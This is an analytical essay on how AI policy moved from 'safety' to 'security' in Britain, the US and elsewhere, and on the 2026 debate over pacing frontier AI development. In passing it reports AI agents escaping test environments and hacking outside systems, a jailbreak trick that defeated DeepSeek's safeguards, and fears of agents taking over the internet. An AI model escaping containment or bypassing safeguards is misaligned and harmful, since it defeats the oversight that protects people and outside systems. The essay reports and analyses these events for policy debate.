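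Some of the new work is hard to describe as security. The societal resilience team, new in 2025, planned to study overreliance on AI, shocks to the labour market and harm to health from unreliable outputs. It gave priority to settings where people encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. A benefits office that uses software to assess claimants would seem to qualify, but the team's list of risks does not include discrimination.

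The AI Security Institute's change of name brought neither a budget cut nor an obvious windfall at first. The institute tells job applicants that it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the Treasury allotted it £240 million in June 2025, which is £60–80 million a year over the three or four years that the review covered. The larger increase came in October 2026, when ministers promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, and these incidents explain the timing better than a change of name 20 months earlier.

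Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government had any other plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

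Kyle was mostly right about the laboratory, but Birtwistle has the better case about the government as a whole. One of the two alternatives Kyle named in his letter, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had given four projects a total of less than half a million pounds in 2024, under 1% of what the institute spends in a year. The other, AI assurance, covers methods for checking AI products in general. If bias was already a minor subject, removing it saved little money, and the announcement may have been meant for listeners abroad. Conservatives in Washington associated work on bias with censorship, and Kyle paired the two within days of Vance's speech. No public document shows that he was responding to American pressure.

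### The American change went further

In March 2025 NIST, the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute, issued a new agreement for outside research partners. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, examine foreign systems, and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American products.

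The White House set out the wider programme in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, known as the AI Action Plan. Most of its more than 90 proposals concern faster innovation, data centres and exports of American technology. It directed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. But it also called for three things safety researchers had wanted: research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

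CAISI's study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that autumn, illustrates the new priorities. The center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. American officials were still measuring bias, but they now meant political slant, often a rival state's, rather than unequal treatment of women or Black people.

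### The innovation framing behind the shift

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifesto-style texts. One comes from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and another from DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. The investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the third. For each text, the researchers ask what future it describes, who gains and loses, what technology is for, and how much people can still change.

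| Text | What to fear | Who should lead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI that disempowers or kills everyone | Governments acting together | An international "off switch" for development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Stagnation, pessimism and overregulation | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Faster building, fewer rules |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that deepens existing inequality | The communities it affects | Paid community participation; refusal to build harmful systems |

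Andreessen argues that everything good follows from growth and that only technology can provide growth without limit. He concludes that anyone who slows technology does harm, whatever their reason, and he treats worries about extinction and about ethics as the same mistake. This helps explain why officials who accept the innovation framing can discard the language of both the extinction and ethics camps, even though those camps rarely agree.

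Security is easier to keep as a priority than safety, because a company loses money if hackers steal its model, and a politician who fears China has a reason to speed up AI development. Kyle made a milder version of this argument in Munich, saying that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it. He sees testing as a way to support growth, whereas Andreessen mostly regards caution as an obstacle to it.

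Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist language, which favours the fastest possible development, in Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI. The likeness is real, but their comparison can prove very little because it uses only three texts, one prominent text per camp. A different choice, such as a safety manifesto that opposes a halt, would have changed the comparison. The researchers also admit that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. They describe the renamed British institute as covering bias, although Kyle had said at least three months earlier that it would not.

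Appointments are better evidence of access. In December 2024, Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, as a White House adviser on AI. Even this does not show an effect on policy, since Trump had already promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, and a president who dislikes regulation will tend to hire people who agree.

### Delhi and governments that put development first

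India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. In just over two years, the title of the series had gone from "safety" to "action" to "impact". The organisers emphasised access to AI, skills and economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration, though the head of the American delegation rejected any global governance of AI. Leading companies promised to publish more data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages.

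For many of the governments in Delhi, the American and British quarrel over words was a side issue. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies from 13 countries. All 13 strategies focus heavily on development. Nigeria links AI to its hope of building a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

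The strategies differ much more on risk. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in two of them (Nigeria and Morocco), medium or medium-high in five and low in six. Most of the risks governments discussed were immediate, such as disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Leaders could also be more optimistic in speeches than in strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low.

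Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments neglect "structural" risks, by which they mean concentrated power, weakened democracy, technological dependence and AI that escapes control. That conclusion depends partly on how they sorted the documents. Kenya's strategy warns about the power of technology platforms and about data colonialism, in which foreign companies profit from a country's data while its people gain little. These seem to be worries about concentrated power and dependence, but the two researchers discuss them among the near-term risks. Kenya's planners may have been thinking of a different structural risk from the one that worries people in London or San Francisco.

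A government that sees the problem this way would want local data centres, bargaining power over data and tests that work in its own languages. The security framing offers little of this to a country that buys its AI from abroad. Iluobe and Selvan report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and cite research showing that tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

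### What "safety" means in three sets of policy texts

Governments can sign the same declaration and still mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences in official texts from the EU, the United States and China, which they date to 2023–2025. They measured which words turn up near "safety" more often than chance would predict:

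1. A program moves a window of 15 terms through the texts, one term at a time.
2. It counts how many windows contain "safety", how many contain a second word and how many contain both.
3. It compares the number that contain both with the number expected if the two words were scattered at random.
4. It converts the result into a score, on which 0 means chance and 1 means that the words always appear together.

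The formula is

score = log₂[P(both) ÷ (P(safety) × P(word))] ÷ −log₂ P(both)

where P is the share of all windows. In the American texts, "safety" is in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15 and both in 14. Guo and Zhang do not give the total, but their scores imply about 2,012. Chance would put the words together in 280 × 15 ÷ 2,012, or about 2.1 windows. The real figure is 6.7 times higher, and the score works out at 0.38.

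| Texts | Word closest to "safety" | Score | Approximate mentions of that word | Next closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.52 | 83 | Security |
| US | Robustness | 0.38 | 1 | Reliability |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 9 | Testing |

Guo and Zhang infer that Europeans treat AI as a product to certify, Americans treat it as a system to make reliable, and the Chinese state treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The European finding is well supported and fits a law modelled on the rules for toys and lifts. The American finding is extremely weak because it rests on "robustness", which seems to have appeared only about once, right beside "safety", since a single mention falls within 15 successive windows. "Harm" appears with "safety" in 147 windows and would be a sounder basis, although it scores only 0.18.

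There are other reasons for caution. Biden's executive order alone is much longer than 2,012 words, so the program probably skipped ordinary words, which means a window may span several sentences. The most frequent term in the American texts is "automated system", which the White House's Blueprint of October 2022 uses often. This suggests that much of the sample comes from a document published before the stated period. Guo and Zhang also did not separate the texts by year, so their figures cannot show whether officials moved from "safety" to "security" in 2025.

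The Chinese texts raise a further problem because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A translator could use it in both the old and new names of the British institute. Chinese officials therefore did not have to choose between the two framings as Kyle did, and a high count of *anquan* does not show which one they meant. Guo and Zhang argue that the three powers are governing different things, and that this makes technical coordination nearly impossible. Word positions cannot establish that, because two governments with different ideas of safety can still agree to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons.

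### Remedies that gained and remedies that lost

The priorities of the security framing are clearest in government spending. In October 2026 Britain announced about £600 million for AI, mostly for defence against health and security threats. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports another £130 million for cyber defence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) still used the innovation framing, presenting the package as a way to spread AI's opportunities and help British firms grow, as well as to keep the country safe.

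OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government thus accepted help from companies whose products its own institute tests. The credits may help research, but they give ministers another reason to avoid a public argument with the companies.

Specialists' priorities also show which remedies the security framing promotes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. The top ten also included sharing incident reports, limiting what AI agents may do and protecting models with tamper-proof hardware. None of the ten concerned discrimination or appeals, as might be expected in a survey about security.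 Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, so they could profit if governments took their advice.

Concern about loss of control fit fairly well into the new language of security. One of the measures the panel rated most cost-effective was studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on. In security terms, such a system is an insider threat, and officials already have methods for dealing with those. People who feared extinction could therefore keep much of their research programme, though it was no longer called "safety".

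Restricted access also gained support. The agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute includes research on giving defenders powerful tools before attackers can get them. That head start may be short. The institute found in 2026 that leading open models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The record on public testing is more mixed. The AI Security Institute still publishes research, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the institute's first public analysis of trends across two years of tests. But outsiders cannot check results that officials share only with allies, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot could repeat the career-advice experiment of 2024.

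Efforts to remedy unfair treatment lost the most in the shift to "security". The British institute stopped looking for bias, and the American government removed fairness from its research agreements. Cooperation with China also became harder to defend. Rishi Sunak had invited Chinese officials to Bletchley, but Kyle said in Munich that the democratic world had to keep its lead in AI.

The new name gave the British institute no power over companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the institute was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

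## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to selected organisations, which could then repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

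Anthropic had treated the danger as a question of who may use a model, as the security framing usually does. By the autumn, the heads of the leading American laboratories were instead describing the problem as the speed at which they were building the next models.

Sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public. The magazine also quoted a prediction that Elon Musk "would never slow down". That summer, the US government held back some models under security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities.

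### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its co-founder Jack Clark, who had opposed licences in 2023; and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into outside systems. Anthropic has disclosed similar but less severe incidents.

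*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, so society might need a way to gain time. But it argued that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. The employees who signed it therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

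The employees' fear of losing control came from the safety framing, and their explanation of why a lab would not slow down alone came from the governance framing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that all the labs might be better off slowing down together, but that each loses if it slows down alone. Allan Dafoe had described much the same problem in 2018. Deborah Stone's objection to such stories is that nobody in particular has to act. The employees answered it by naming a government that could act, but they asked very little of it. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted officials to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

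The vagueness of "pace" helped people with different aims to sign. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compared a "pause" to stepping on a car's brakes and "pace" to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car, at least unless someone could turn the engine off.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that agents as badly behaved as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

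He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies seek agreement with China. Within about an hour, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the essay the same day.

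The security framing limited how much Amodei's plan could slow AI development. He wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Yet he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" to study how to make models safe. Unless China also slows down, he can get that much time only by widening the lead, which helps explain why his safety plan includes tighter export controls on chips.

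On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, with power to block its release or further training.
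- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Thresholds.** A company may not train or deploy a model beyond a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to investor pressure. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work.

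The mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that once self-improvement took off, six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level. The waits would then add up as follows:

- at 14 days each, 6 × 14 = 84 days, or about 12 weeks
- at 60 to 90 days each, 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months

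On this assumption, the legal wait could provide roughly the time Amodei wanted, but Anthropic's own wait could not. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that might be extended. Häggström thinks the laboratories should stop altogether.

### Pausing and pacing compared

Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in March 2023 "made little sense back then". The models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from them. In the November essay he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

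| | 2023 pause letter | Amodei's plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training, internal use and release of frontier models |
| Starting point | Everyone stops | Everyone continues unless a test or threshold blocks them |
| Length | At least six months | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Who enforces it | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Government agencies and licensed testers |
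| Rival states | No separate plan | Talks with China, with export controls kept |

His objection is strong for research on the models themselves but weaker for building institutions. The Future of Life Institute's staff had also wanted new regulators, audits and a way to track computing power, none of which required more capable models. In July 2026 Amodei signed a letter complaining that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. Governments could have spent the intervening three years developing some of them.

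His plan is stricter in one way than California's SB 1047, parts of which he opposed in 2024. That bill would have blocked unsafe releases, but he now wants officials to be able to block training too.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the AI Safety Newsletter says more than 50,000 people signed. Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a compulsory pause by September 2026. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have publicly put safety first to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If so, "pacing" offered legislators a way to respond to public alarm without stopping any company.

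### Whose interests pacing would serve

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, it would show they only wanted favourable rules. Anthropic's delays met part of that challenge. By then, however, his objection was about cost. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that companies making small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

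Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, so the makers of small models would mostly escape these costs. Sacks's objection applies better to a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. The exemption also has a drawback, because safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thought Amodei was sincere but should not be setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complained that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and had not put off its share sale. He was particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. He argued that bank supervisors can do their job because the law puts them there and large fines back them up, but that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers at the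 next desk will eventually want jobs at the company. He compared them to Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen.

Karpf overstated Amodei's faith in self-regulation, since even in the September essay Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But Karpf's worry about independence remains. Since October, Anthropic has let staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down, so its publication is weak evidence of what would happen to a report that embarrassed him.

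The sharpest attack came from within the safety movement. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement of 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and some people who favour faster development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

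Amodei's November essay responds to the same complaint. He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, because they copy whatever helps it recruit staff. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that rivals copy the leader's practices, but thinks that they also copy the race to superintelligence and that even the best current practices fall far short.

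These critics belong to different camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the factions, describes many competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Its portraits include Amodei, Sacks, Timnit Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Sacks and Karpf both accuse Anthropic of writing rules for its own benefit, but Sacks objects to the burden of regulation, while Karpf cites an argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable.

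The ethics researchers who replied to the 2023 letter, including Gebru and Emily Bender, had already blamed AI's risks on companies' choices, not on an uncontrollable race. Amodei now agrees that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", but he sees this as a reason for careful people to keep building. None of his five rules deals with discrimination, training data or the treatment of workers, although the researchers had asked for laws on the last two. He comes closest to their position on liability, where he wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety rule.

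### Money and the midterm elections

Opponents of regulation had prepared for an election fight. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported in the spring of 2026 that Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of campaign groups, had disclosed raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards.

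By October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) was describing AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. Transformer's main funder also finances AI safety work. Even if the outlet's assessment is right, the result is weak evidence that either side's spending had much effect, because many candidates would have won anyway in a national swing to the Democrats.

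Amodei has asked the new Congress, which meets in January, to let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as wanting "a floor rather than a ceiling". This puts him at odds with the companies that have spent two years trying to override state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

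### Speeches, promises and laws

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Brockman also called for limits on AI. They wanted the laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They warned that even perfectly aligned AI could be "beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Brockman had earlier backed a campaign against the politicians most likely to impose limits on AI.

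| Proposal or measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower development | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind support it in public statements |
| White House accord of 29 September | Six companies signed; voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | In effect; the company can end either |
| Amodei's five rules | Congress has not adopted them |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for 2027 |
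| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding law |

The White House accord answered a demand for limits with promises from AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, it had not done so, and VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

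Britain is trying to move the subject to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed Manchester Compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Hassabis endorsed the idea. A company risks little by endorsing a principle that does not yet assign specific duties. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

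The European Union already has a law it can enforce, the AI Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over the agents that left test environments. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act on what happens inside a laboratory before a model goes on sale, and Amodei and the July signatories expect AI to start building its successors there.
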